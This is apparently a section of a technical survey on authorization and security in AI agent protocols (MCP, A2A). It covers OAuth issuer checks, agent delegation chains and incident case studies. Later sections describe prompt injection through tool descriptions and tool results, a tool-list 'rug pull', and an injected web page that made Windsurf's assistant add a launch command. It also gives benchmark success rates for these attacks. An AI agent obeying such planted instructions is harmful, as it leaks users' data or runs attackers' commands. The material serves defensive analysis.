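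The response was Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension that lets a company's administrators decide centrally which servers employees can use. Those servers are already connected when employees first log in, with no consent screen for each one. The Model Context Protocol blog announced in mid-2026 that the extension was stable.

### How the issuer check reached MCP

The issuer check, in which a client compares the name in an authorization server's answer with the one it expected, reached MCP ten years after researchers described the mix-up attack:

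| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Researchers describe the mix-up attack |
| 2022 | The IETF publishes the issuer check as RFC 9207 |
| January 2025 | RFC 9700 requires a mix-up defence in applications that use several authorization servers |
| 26 March 2025 | MCP adopts OAuth without naming a mix-up defence |
| 25 March 2026 | Emily Lauber of Microsoft proposes the issuer check for MCP as SEP-2468 |
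| 21 May 2026 | The maintainers freeze the text that includes it |
| 28 July 2026 | The check becomes part of MCP |

The March 2025 rules did tell developers to follow OAuth 2.1's security best practices in general. Developers might have found the problem by reading all of those practices, but not by working from MCP's own text alone.

*Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) explains why MCP couldn't use the older defence, which gives a client a separate redirect address for each authorization server. A client's metadata document is a fixed file, so it can't list an address for every authorization server the client might use. The method that solved the registration problem in November 2025 therefore ruled out one of the two known defences against mix-up attacks. Dynamic registration could still have supported separate addresses, but the maintainers were moving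 away from it.

Lauber also rejected the idea of a new field just for MCP, because OAuth already had one. The proposal departs from RFC 9207 on one point. The RFC recommends that a client discard an answer containing an issuer if the server hasn't advertised that it sends one, but leaves the decision to local policy. Lauber noted that servers often start sending the field before they update their descriptions, so discarding it would break honest logins without making anyone safer. MCP clients compare the name whenever they receive one:

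| Authorization server's description | Issuer in the answer | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an issuer | Present | Compare it with the expected name |
| Promises an issuer | Missing | Reject the answer |
| Promises nothing | Present | Compare it with the expected name |
| Promises nothing | Missing | Continue |

The names must match character for character. Clients can't change capitalization or remove a final slash before comparing them, because a looser comparison might accept a near-identical name. The client must also record the expected name before it redirects the user, and take that name from a description it has already validated.

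The last row leaves a gap. During a mix-up attack, the client believes it is using the attacker's authorization server, so it consults the attacker's description, which can omit any commitment to name the server in responses. If the honest server's response also lacks the field containing its name, the client has nothing to compare and continues. Users are therefore protected only at authorization servers that send this field. Under the July rules, servers SHOULD send it, and the maintainers expect to make that a MUST in a later version.

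The requirement can also break applications that receive the login response themselves and pass only the code to their MCP library. If the authorization server advertises the issuer field, the updated library will reject their logins until they pass on the issuer too.

Lauber's proposal was one of six on authorization in the July 2026 version. Another, SEP-2352, requires a client to store each authorization server's credentials under that server's name and never use them with another. If an expense company changes its login provider, the assistant has to register again. SEP-837 requires clients that use dynamic registration to declare what kind of application they are, because some authorization servers treated desktop programs as websites and refused their local redirect addresses. The other three clarify how clients request long-lasting access, how they add permissions, and where they look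 for an authorization server's description.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the first three of these under "Minor changes" and dynamic registration as deprecated, though dynamic registration remains available for authorization servers that don't support metadata documents.

### What is still optional

Authorization has been optional in every version of the Model Context Protocol since March 2025, and under the current rules STDIO servers, which run locally, SHOULD NOT use the authorization scheme. They take their credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. This makes sense because the host launches the server itself, so a browser login to reach it would achieve little. But the credential is often a fixed key for an online service, and none of the rules about audiences, issuers or consent apply to it.

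MCP tokens are also still bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. In an April 2025 proposal, Delimarsky asked whether clients should have to prove with each request that they hold a secret key, and noted that this would mean extra work for client developers. In August 2026 the MCP roadmap still listed finishing that feature as future work.

The rules also have limited influence over authorization servers, which are mostly general login products from other companies, with many customers that have nothing to do with MCP. MCP's maintainers can write that an authorization server MUST support a feature, but the vendor will probably decide based on demand from all its customers. This helps explain why the strongest rules in each version apply to clients and MCP servers.

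### How many servers follow the rules?

MCP does not require servers to have a login, so the 40.55% of servers that Zhou and colleagues found open were compliant, however risky that was. Those that relied on fixed keys did not follow a recommendation. Only the 2,428 that used OAuth could have followed MCP's full authorization scheme.

The June 2025 version of the specification marks authorization as OPTIONAL (Model Context Protocol, 2025), but some researchers have mistaken it for a requirement. Zhou and colleagues call OAuth mandatory from March 2025, and Sohail writes that the June version required it for all hosted servers.

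Zhou and colleagues also tested the OAuth servers for flaws. Of the 2,428, 1,118 offered dynamic registration, which their tool needed to connect automatically. They removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, including 316 behind company access controls, which left 119. Every one had at least one flaw, and together they had 325, nearly three each. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the servers, and flaws in protecting clients that run on users' own devices affected 85.7%. The team reported its findings to the companies and obtained nine entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities.

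These percentages probably overstate the problem for MCP as a whole. The sample left out every server without dynamic registration and many that companies had restricted, which may well be better run. Still, the flaws were common among servers ordinary users could connect to.

The tests came before the July 2026 release. Its main authorization rules apply to clients, so a survey of servers couldn't reveal much about them anyway. Placing the rules on clients should speed up adoption, since a few companies make the most popular assistants. Anthropic announced on the day of the release that it was adding support across its Claude products. Authorization servers will probably take longer to start sending the issuer, and until they do, clients will have no issuer to check.

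### Ordinary iteration or avoidable repetition?

In MCP's defense, its designers chose OAuth instead of inventing something new. Parecki (2026), in the description of a conference talk, said that many people felt a strong urge to rewrite authorization for AI agents, but argued that MCP was reshaping OAuth, not abandoning it. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the July changes as clarifications that apply long-established practice to a new setting.

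Tabata's point also supports the critics. If experts had understood these practices for years, MCP could have included them from the start. Comparing the date of each remedy with the date MCP adopted it helps to separate the two cases:

| Remedy | When it became available | When MCP adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| PKCE | 2015 | March 2025, in the first OAuth rules |
| Tokens with a named audience | 2020 | June 2025 |
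| File naming the authorization server | April 2025 | June 2025 |
| Issuer check | 2022 | July 2026 |
| Client metadata documents | Still an IETF draft | November 2025 |

"Ordinary iteration" is a better description for the file naming the authorization server and for client metadata documents. According to the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata* (2025) page, RFC 9728, which defines the file, came out on 23 April 2025, four weeks after MCP's first OAuth rules. Work on the RFC had started in 2016, but the working group didn't adopt it until 2023, after Parecki had argued that clients needed it. MCP's early version required servers to give the file's address in an error message. The RFC makes this optional, and a later MCP proposal changed the rule to match.

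MCP's delays in adding named audiences and the issuer check are harder to excuse. Both remedies were already standards, and RFC 9700 had covered the problems they address two months before MCP adopted OAuth. MCP added named audiences after only three months, though some servers from that period may still be running. It took sixteen months to add the issuer check. Patchy support among authorization servers doesn't justify that delay, because the rule MCP eventually adopted works with servers that don't send the issuer field, and the maintainers said the check takes little effort.

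More expert review might not have prevented this omission. Parecki was one of the people best placed to spot it, but his April 2025 critique covered audiences, registration and discovery without mentioning mix-up attacks. A year later, Lauber thanked Parecki and other reviewers for their help with SEP-2468. Checking MCP against each requirement in RFC 9700 would have exposed the gap in March 2025.

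## How can an agent prove who it is and for whom it acts?

OAuth connects a user, one application and one service, and so do MCP's authorization rules. But agents pass work to other agents. Suppose the employee has 500 dollars for a trip to a client. The assistant books the train itself and asks a travel agency's agent to find a hotel. That agent passes the job to a booking agent at a third company, which calls a hotel chain's booking tool. The client takes three days to confirm the date, so the request reaches the hotel chain days after the employee last approved anything.

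### What the hotel chain can't tell

*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) illustrates the same problem with a car rental. The last company in the chain needs to verify that the authority came from the person and that nobody along the way took more authority than they were given, without going back to everyone involved. Because the task runs for days, the company should also know whether the authority still holds.

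Passing the employee's access token down the chain doesn't meet these needs. A token that the assistant uses at the travel agency might contain:

```
{
  "sub":       "employee-417",
  "client_id": "assistant",
  "aud":       "https://travel.example",
  "scope":     "trips:book"
}
```

The token's "sub" field identifies the user, and "client_id" identifies the application. Neither identifies the travel agency's agent or the booking agent, and nothing in the token shows that the employee wanted a hotel. The token's audience is the travel agency, so the hotel chain should refuse it.

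Token Exchange (RFC 8693), an OAuth extension, lets a company swap a token for one meant for the next service. The new token can list the earlier parties, but under the RFC, services must base their decisions only on the user and the current party.

In *AAuth Protocol*, Dick Hardt (2026), who became the editor of OAuth 2.0 after Hammer left, traces the problem to how OAuth identifies applications. Each authorization server issues its own identifiers, so an application's identifier at Google isn't valid at GitHub. MCP's client metadata documents partly solve this by identifying an application with a web address that is the same at every server. But every running copy of a product, such as the assistant, shares that address. Hardt adds that agents may need new permissions long after the user started the task.

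### A2A's agent card

The A2A specification treats agents as ordinary business applications and relies on existing web security to identify them. Every A2A server must publish an agent card, for which the standard location is `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on its own domain. Part of the travel agency's card might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "Hotel Finder",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "https://travel.example/a2a",
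      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "securitySchemes": {
    "login": { "openIdConnectSecurityScheme": {
      "openIdConnectUrl":
        "https://login.travel.example/.well-known/openid-configuration" } }
  }
}
```

The assistant reads the card to find where to send tasks and which login the agency requires, in this case OpenID Connect, a sign-in system built on OAuth. It then gets a credential and attaches it to every request. A2A doesn't define how the assistant gets the credential, and its 2025 text didn't either.

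An A2A server MUST authenticate every request according to the requirements on its card. The card can declare no login, which leaves the server nothing to check. A2A is stricter about existing tasks. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from the agent infrastructure project AGNTCY, explains that servers must check the caller's permission on every operation, before any lookup that might reveal whether a task exists. MCP's Tasks extension left out a similar rule.

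The card itself could be a fake. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a framework for building agents, explains that someone who substitutes a card can redirect tasks to another host, remove the login requirement or advertise skills that the real agent lacks. Version 0.3 of A2A, from July 2025, added a field for signatures. Version 1.0, which the project froze around March 2026, specified how to produce and check them, according to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*:

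1. The agency removes the signature field and certain default values from the card.
2. It rewrites the rest in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no spare spaces, so that any two programs get identical text from the same card.
3. It signs that text with a private key and adds the signature to the card, with the key's name and, if it wishes, a web address for the matching public key.
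4. The assistant repeats the first two steps on the card it received and checks the signature with the public key.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key wrote the card. If the assistant takes the key from an address on the card, an impostor's card can point to the impostor's key. Ghumare therefore advises clients to decide separately whether they trust the organisation behind the key. A2A forbids clients to use revoked keys, but its signing rules don't specify how a client can check whether a key has been revoked.

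| What A2A 1.0 asks for | Strength |
|---|---|
| Encrypt connections in production | MUST |
| Authenticate every request as the card declares | MUST |
| List only the tasks that the caller may see | MUST |
| Check the server's TLS certificate | SHOULD |
| Verify a signature before trusting a card | SHOULD |
| Sign the card | MAY |
| Show for whom the calling agent acts | No standard method |

The last row matters most to the hotel chain. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *InterSAGE* that A2A doesn't yet standardise delegation chains, the records of who passed authority to whom.

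A2A lets an agent ask for more authority partway through a task. If the booking agent needs approval for a non-refundable room, it changes the task's state to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains why. The travel agency's agent can do the same with its own task, which passes the request back to the assistant and the employee. A2A recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that asked, because every agent in the chain could read a credential sent back through it.

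### Reusing the identity systems companies already have

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, argue that existing standards cover most of what agents need. The group includes Parecki and works at six companies, among them Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta. Their July 2026 draft treats an agent as a "workload", the industry's word for a running program, and gives it the kind of identity that large companies already give their internal services. An IETF group, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), is standardising such identities. Companies already widely use one system of this kind, SPIFFE.

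For the booking agent, the process would go like this:

1. The platform that runs the agent checks its software and surroundings. It then issues a short-lived credential that ties an identifier, such as `spiffe://bookings.example/hotel-agent`, to a cryptographic key.
2. The agent proves that it holds the key, either when it opens a TLS connection or by signing each request. Signing works better where a gateway ends one TLS connection and starts another.
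3. The agent uses the credential to get an OAuth token, which names the agent as the client and the user as the subject.
4. If the service belongs to another company, the agent exchanges its token for a signed statement, then presents that statement to the other company's authorization server to get a token there.

The fourth step works only if the other authorization server already trusts whoever signed the statement. Companies that share a login provider have that trust, but a booking firm and a hotel chain that have never dealt with each other don't. Hardt similarly objects that SPIFFE and WIMSE work only inside one enterprise.

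Two of the draft's rules address problems specific to agents. The first is that the language model must never have access to credentials, as Kenton Varda had argued, because a planted instruction could make it reveal them. The second is that a click on "approve" inside the assistant counts as authorization only once the agent has turned it into an approval at the authorization server, for example through a notification on the employee's phone. Under MCP, a server can't tell whether anybody clicked "yes", and this rule would give it evidence. Kasselman and colleagues concede that the existing standard for such notifications fits poorly when approval comes in the middle of a task. They also leave open how an agent should turn a request like "arrange my trip" into a list of permissions.

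### Giving each agent its own key

Hardt's alternative, AAuth, starts with the agent's identity and adds permissions afterwards. Each running copy of an agent has its own key and an identifier such as `aauth:assistant-7@assistant.example`. An "agent provider", which could be the assistant's maker, vouches that the key belongs to that identifier. The agent signs every request with its key, so none of its tokens is a bearer token. It registers through its first request instead of in advance.

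AAuth also introduces a "person server", which the user chooses and which represents the user to everyone else. Suppose an agent working for the employee asks the hotel chain for a room:

1. The agent gets a "person token" for the hotel chain from the person server. It identifies the employee but grants no permission.
2. The agent presents this token to the hotel chain, which returns a signed description of the permission the agent needs.
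3. The agent takes the description to the person server, which asks the employee if necessary and issues an authorization token.
4. The agent sends that token to the hotel chain with a signed request.

In a simpler arrangement, a service can skip the person server and decide based on the agent's identity alone, much as it would with an API key. With a person server, the hotel chain receives the employee's identity but not the agent's identifier. Kasselman and colleagues put both in the token, so a hotel chain using their design could block a single misbehaving agent. Under AAuth, the person server keeps the record of what the agent did, which makes the server an attractive target for attackers, as the draft acknowledges.

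The IETF's Web Bot Auth group, formed in October 2025, is working on the narrower problem of how websites can tell which company runs an automated visitor. Sites now rely on network addresses, shared keys or whatever name the visitor gives. The group is discussing a signature on each web request, which the site would check against a key linked to the operator's domain. Under the charter in the IETF's *WG Action* (2025), the group's work covers AI agents that visit websites meant for people. It excludes agent-to-agent interfaces and doesn't identify the user. If the booking agent used the hotel chain's public website, a signature could show which company ran the agent, but not that the employee had sent it.

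A fourth approach uses decentralised identifiers, a W3C standard. Each identifier leads to a document listing its owner's public keys, and the owner doesn't need an account with a central provider. Other parties can issue signed statements about the owner, called verifiable credentials. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) reports that the Agent Network Protocol uses these identifiers. Zou and colleagues propose a design called InterSAGE, which adds separate signatures for an agent's developer, its code, its operator and the setting where it runs. Someone who broke into the booking company could then misuse its agent but couldn't pass off altered code as the developer's. The hotel chain would still have to decide which signers to trust. Zou and colleagues leave detailed proofs and performance tests to later papers.

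| Design | What it proves | To whom | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed A2A card | That the holder of a key wrote the description | An agent about to send a task | Clients must reject expired or revoked keys |
| Workload identity with OAuth | Which agent is calling, and for which user | Services whose authorization server trusts the issuer | Short expiry, plus optional warnings between companies |
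| AAuth | That the caller holds its key and, in most modes, for whom it acts | Services that adopt AAuth | Expiry, or a revocation request |
| Web Bot Auth | Which operator runs the visitor | Websites meant for people | The group left key management to a later document |
| Decentralised identifiers | Whatever the signed credentials attest | Anyone who trusts their issuers | The owner replaces the key, or the issuer withdraws the credential |

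### From 500 dollars to 200

Identity alone doesn't limit what the booking agent can spend. For that, each party has to pass on less authority than it holds, or at most the same. In Hassan's design, a request includes a chain of signed grants, which he calls links:

| Link | From | To | Permission | Limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Employee | Assistant | Trains, hotels | $500 | 30 June |
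| 1 | Assistant | Travel agency's agent | Hotels | $200 | 20 June |
| 2 | Travel agency's agent | Booking agent | Hotels | $200 | 20 June |

The hotel chain compares every link with the one before it:

```
permissions(i)  must be a subset of  permissions(i-1)
limit(i)   <=  limit(i-1)
expiry(i)  <=  expiry(i-1)
```

Hassan's draft doesn't define a limit in dollars, but its general rule for maximums works for one.

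Suppose the travel agency's agent writes a limit of 450 dollars into link 2. A hotel chain that compared this only with the employee's original limit of 500 would accept it. If it also compares the 450 with the 200 in link 1, it will see that the limit was raised and must reject the whole chain of links. The rules also forbid leaving the limit out of link 2, because otherwise an agent could easily remove the limit that way.

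These comparisons check one branch at a time. The assistant could authorize the travel agency to spend 200 dollars and a rail company's agent to spend 400, and both chains would pass although the total is 600. The booking agent might also present its 200-dollar grant to two hotels. To prevent this, somebody has to keep a running total. Hassan includes a cumulative budget that the checking service tracks, but if a hotel chain and a railway each kept their own count, neither would detect the overspending.

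Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens for calls inside one company. Each token is tied to one transaction and its details, such as the amount, so someone who found a hotel booking's token in a log file couldn't use it to book a more expensive room.

Strict narrowing doesn't suit every task. At an IETF meeting in Vienna on 23 July 2026, Justin Richer argued that passing on a task often expands rights within a limited scope, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). For example, the travel agency's agent may need to let the booking agent use the agency's discount code, which the employee never had. Hassan's rules would not allow that right to be added to the chain, so the agency would have to issue a separate grant of its own.

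### Cancelling the trip

Now suppose the employee cancels on the second day. Kasselman and colleagues rely mainly on credentials that expire quickly. If a token lasts 15 minutes and the authorization server refuses to renew it, the agent loses access within 15 minutes of the cancellation. But an agent that needed continuous access for three days would have to renew the token 288 times. Companies may also subscribe to one another's warnings, such as a notice that a session has ended, and must stop accepting the old tokens when they receive one. Subscribing is optional, so the hotel chain might never get the notice.

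By contrast, the hotel chain can check Hassan's chain of grants without contacting anyone, but this also means it can't discover a cancellation before the expiry date. Narrowing a grant doesn't reduce what the earlier parties hold either, so the assistant still has its 500-dollar grant after passing on 200. Hassan acknowledges this and offers no fix, though he points to another draft that suggests short lifetimes, tying grants to their holders' keys, and published lists of cancelled grants. Such a list would let the hotel chain spot the cancellation but would require another lookup.

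Cancelling a grant in the middle of the chain is harder. If the employer stops trusting the travel agency, it should be able to cancel link 1, and link 2 should fail with it. Alan Karp, quoted by Hardman (2026) on a W3C mailing list, argued that this takes more information than deciding whether to honour a request. He suggested giving each party an opaque identifier, so that each one could hold the next responsible without revealing names. AAuth's draft includes a revocation procedure that cascades from one token to others. The IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a draft by an individual contributor, also promises cascading revocation, using existing mechanisms.

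In Vienna, Pamela Dingle warned that starting a session is easy and revoking it is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available. Naveed Ihsanullah noted that months after a session has ended and its credentials have expired, somebody may ask who was answerable for a booking. WIMSE and OAuth credentials identify a running program, and Ihsanullah asked where the standards would record its lasting owner. AAuth partly addresses this by defining the "person" as the user or organisation accountable for the agent.

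### Does OAuth fit?

The Vienna meeting was held to decide whether the IETF should form a working group on agent communication. Kathleen Moriarty wrote in the meeting's chat that OAuth had been found not to fit, and mentioned proposals from Hardt and from Kasselman. Suresh Krishnan of Cisco expected the OAuth group to handle questions of what an agent may do. He wanted the new group to show how existing work, such as WIMSE and OAuth, fits together.

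The two positions may be closer than they sound. Kasselman's draft, which Moriarty offered as an alternative, extends OAuth in several ways. If Moriarty meant that the basic exchange between a user, an application and a service is too limited for a chain of agents, Krishnan could agree. The main disagreement is with Hardt, who wants a new protocol. Reusing OAuth lets companies keep their login systems, and it works best between companies that already trust each other. AAuth works better between parties with no existing relationship, but services have to adopt new tokens and signatures, and users need a person server.

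Stephen Farrell doubted that either side was ready. He said the authorization information agents would have to pass around was very complicated, and nobody had a proof of concept for handling it safely. He suggested that the IETF wait for others to produce one and then fill the gaps. Cullen Jennings of Cisco agreed that it might not be possible today to make some uses reasonably secure, but he saw the IETF's rigour as a reason to do the work there.

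Waiting is also risky. Suhas Nandakumar, speaking as an implementer, described dozens of agent frameworks with no common format and with security gaps from "ambient keys", credentials that anything the agent runs can access. Developers will keep building on these frameworks while the IETF waits.

Some working systems exist. In April the identity company Vouched gave a W3C group a live demonstration of MCP-I, its scheme for agent identity and delegation, with delegation credentials and an audit trail in use (W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026)). Answering Farrell's objection would take a harder test, in which one of the companies in the chain tries to cheat.

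## Which failures of agent protocols can a standard prevent?

The failures that companies reported in 2025 and 2026 mostly involved a single MCP server in each case rather than a chain of agents. In one of the most serious, Mittwald, a German company that hosts websites for web agencies, noticed unusual behaviour in its systems on 4 November 2026 and traced it to its MCP server, which let customers manage their accounts through an AI assistant. Martin (2026) reported in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that an attacker had gone undetected for eight days and compromised 56 customer projects.

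### Six incidents

The Mittwald attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October and then behaved like an ordinary customer for several days, according to *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026), which bases its timeline on the company's statements. On 27 October the attacker opened a new account and, five minutes later, used the flaw to gain access to the session tokens of customers who had connected an assistant. A session token proves that someone has already logged in, so the attacker needed no password or second factor. Each token gave access to every project its owner could reach.

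Mittwald shut the server down, revoked all tokens and blocked API keys as a precaution. It also asked customers who had used the server since 27 October to change their passwords, delete any access keys they didn't recognise and replace the credentials stored in their projects (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Mittwald*). On 13 November the server was still offline, and Mittwald hadn't disclosed the flaw or whether it was in its own code or an MCP library, so calling it a software fault is only a best guess. Cornelißen advises customers of other companies to check whether they can restrict such tokens to single projects or to read-only access. MCP supports narrow permissions, but each server's owner decides how finely to divide them.

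The MCP project had found faults in its own software two weeks earlier. On 20 October it published five advisories for its official TypeScript library, which developers use to build servers and clients. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *MCP-SDK* that one fault could send a client's answers to another client. Another let servers accept tokens issued for a different service, which MCP's rules had forbidden since June 2025. The project released fixed versions, but three of the five faults also require developers to change their own code or settings.

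MCP has a vaguer rule, which gave less protection. It requires servers to validate all tool inputs but doesn't tell developers which addresses to refuse. Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, a French government agency and an Indonesian city all fixed the same flaw in their MCP servers, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026). The flaw, server-side request forgery, lets an outsider make a server fetch an address of the outsider's choosing, which may be inside the owner's private network. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who reported the flaw, argues in an individual IETF draft that MCP has no normative security requirements (Mohiuddin), but that goes too far, because the input validation rule is one.

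IBM's bulletin of 28 October concerned an unsafe default in Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 had automatic login on by default, so a stranger who sent a request to the login address received a full administrator session. An earlier fix had shortened these sessions but still gave them to strangers. OAuth providers used a similar stopgap in 2009, when they shortened the life of request tokens.

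A company that hosts many servers can give each one a login by default, but a deployment mistake by the company puts all of them at risk. Ferry's *From Path Traversal to Supply Chain Compromise* describes a configuration mistake at a popular MCP hosting service that exposed administrator credentials, more than 3,000 hosted servers and their customers' API keys. The service fixed it quickly.

The remaining case involved deliberate harm. The package postmark-mcp, which had about 1,500 downloads a week, let assistants send email. In version 1.0.16 its developer added a line of code that blind-copied every message to an outside address. The copied mail included password resets, invoices and internal memos, according to Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem*. The only remedy for users was to remove the package and replace any password or key emailed since September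 2025, as BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP Server discovered, stealing data from AI-Powered email systems* advised. The server could still answer every MCP request correctly, because the copying took place between the server and the email service.

| Incident | Who was affected | Where the fault lay | Would following MCP's text have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Anyone who sent email through it | Software, deliberately | No |
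| Hosting service | Over 3,000 servers and their customers | Deployment | No |
| Request forgery | At least five organisations | Software | Perhaps, but the rule lacks detail |
| TypeScript library | Web servers and some clients built with it | Software | Yes, for the token fault |
| Langflow | Users of versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | Software, through a default | No, because MCP leaves login optional |
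| Mittwald | Owners of 56 projects | Probably software | Unknown until Mittwald names the cause |

### When a valid message carries an instruction

Any web service could have had most of these faults. Agent protocols add a different kind, which comes from how a language model uses the messages. An MCP server might describe its calendar tool like this:

```
{
  "name": "list_events",
  "description": "Returns the user's calendar events for one day.",
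  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "date": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["date"]
  }
}
```

Ordinary code can check a call against a tool's input schema and reject one that has no date. It can't check the tool's description this way, because any sentence is a valid description. The model uses that sentence to decide when and how to call the tool. Tool results have the same problem, since a calendar event's text field can contain anything somebody typed into it.

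A wrong version number can break a TLS connection, but the software won't treat it as a request to do something else. A language model gets the employee's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results as one input. Database programmers had a similar problem when text that users typed into forms ended up inside commands, and they solved it by sending commands and data separately. Models have no equally reliable separation. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers conceded that models follow instructions in the content they read and can't reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's.

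Researchers use the term "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions that whoever runs the server puts in a tool description. Instructions can also appear in a tool's results, where anyone who can write to the data can plant them, for example a stranger who sends a calendar invitation.

The maintainers' post mentions a demonstration that used a malicious Google Calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a local tool that runs code. It explains the danger by citing the web developer Simon Willison, who warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out in one agent. The maintainers point out that a code tool built into the host would be just as dangerous as one connected through MCP. But MCP makes such combinations easy, because users routinely connect servers from several companies in one session. No server's owner can know what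 else is connected.

### How often planted instructions work

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) tested 12 types of attack with 709 tools in 10 scenarios. The researchers ran the tools instead of only simulating the model's choice, so an attack counted by its effect. The results for four open models show how much depends on where the attack is placed:

| Model | Instruction in the tool's description | Tool asks for data outside its task | Result poses as the user | Result reports a false error |
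|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 46% | 35% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 59% | 43% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 99% | 64% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1% | 83% | 69% | 67% |

Plain instructions in descriptions rarely worked, but false messages in results often did. Among the Llama models, the newest was the most likely to hand over data that a tool shouldn't have needed, perhaps because it filled in tool inputs more faithfully. The benchmark also included instructions planted in retrieved documents. None of these succeeded against the four models, but the models almost never completed those tasks, so this isn't evidence that they can resist such attacks.

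Attackers can also put instructions in tool descriptions. *MCPTox* (2025) used tools from more than 45 real MCP servers, with poisoned descriptions written for the test, and the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. Instructions that another benchmark had designed for tool results were less effective when moved into descriptions. The paper explains that a result is the newest text in the model's input, while a description is one of many it received earlier. An attacker therefore needs different wording for each place, and a test with the wrong wording makes a model look safer than it is.

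The 2025 tests used the models in the table, which are older and smaller than those in current assistants, so the percentages don't apply to those assistants. The host also makes a difference. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) ran the same poisoning attacks on seven clients, six of which used the same model. The attacks succeeded on some clients and failed on others because their safeguards differed. By contrast, *MCPSecBench* (2025) added a malicious tool whose description closely matched the user's request, and the attack succeeded every time on all three hosts it tested.

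### What the specification leaves to others

The July release didn't change the maintainers' position that MCP "cannot enforce" principles such as user consent. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the final text, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own. The security rules on that page vary in strength:

| Rule | Strength |
|---|---|
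| Servers validate all tool inputs | MUST |
| Servers sanitize tool outputs | MUST |
| Clients distrust a tool's declared properties unless they trust the server | MUST |
| A person is able to refuse tool calls | SHOULD |
| Clients show the inputs to the user before making a call | SHOULD |
| Servers that support change notices announce a new tool list | SHOULD |

Only honest servers will follow the first two rules. "Sanitize" has a clear meaning for web pages, where a program can neutralise the few characters that mark the start of code, but ordinary sentences have no such set of characters. "Please move Tuesday's meeting" in a calendar event might be an ordinary note or an attempt to steer the assistant, and the server can't distinguish the two.

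A server's list of tools MAY also change, so a server could offer a harmless description while the employee reviews it and replace it a week later without breaking a rule. Security researchers call this a rug pull. Most clients don't compare a tool's definition with the one from the previous session, according to *MCP Security Best Practices*, which cites guidance from OWASP, a non-profit group for software security. The July changes don't add signatures or fixed versions for descriptions.

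The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, wrote in May 2026 that MCP's specification "falls short on key security and privacy protections". The July release addressed some of this criticism. Akamai, a network and security company, says the release removed several old risks, including the hijacking of protocol sessions, but warns of new ones because applications now have to manage their own state.

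The shopping-basket example on the Tools page illustrates the new risk. To remember a basket between calls, a server returns an identifier that the model includes in later calls. The page advises servers to check on every call whether the caller is allowed to use that identifier, since "a handle is a name, not a capability". But the maintainers mark this part of the page as non-normative guidance, so a server that skips the check still conforms. If that server's identifiers are guessable, one customer could open another's basket. A standard can prevent this fault by making the check a MUST, as MCP's accepted proposal for Tasks does for the equivalent check.

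### Is running the configured command a fault?

The most public argument over what MCP should prevent is about servers that run on the user's computer. To start one, the host reads a command from a configuration file and runs it. In 2026 OX Security, a software security company, called this a flaw in the protocol's architecture, because anyone who can change that file can run any command on the machine. TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability* (2026) reports OX's estimates of more than 150 million downloads and over 200,000 potentially exposed servers, and that the research led to more than ten entries in the CVE catalogue.

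For example, an attacker could hide an instruction in a web page they controlled to make the AI assistant in Windsurf, a programming tool, add a launch command to the configuration file. Windsurf saved the change and ran the command without asking the developer, according to TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*.

Anthropic, Microsoft and LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, all replied that the behaviour was expected. They argued mainly that a universal standard shouldn't limit what developers can launch, and Anthropic said developers were responsible for checking the inputs that reach the command. The security company ARMO also defended the design. It compared launching a local server to installing a software package, which also runs other people's code, and advised teams to vet both in the same way. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives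 every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports this view and cautions that nobody had verified OX's figures and that automated systems inflate download counts.

The defenders are right about a configuration file that only its owner can edit. The feature is meant to run a command the user chose, and a protocol can't judge whether the program is trustworthy. ARMO's comparison is also a large concession, because postmark-mcp was such a package. The critics are right about products that let other people's text reach the file, because a stranger can then gain the user's authority over the computer. More than ten CVE entries suggest that leaving the check to each developer didn't work well.

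The dispute resembles the one over TLS renegotiation, when the protocol's designers and application developers each relied on the other to make a check. A workable rule would require the host to show the user the exact command and get approval before running a new or changed entry. Developers could still launch what they like, and Windsurf would have violated the rule. It wouldn't protect a user who approves a malicious package, so the vetting ARMO recommends would still be necessary.

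### One permission covers many actions

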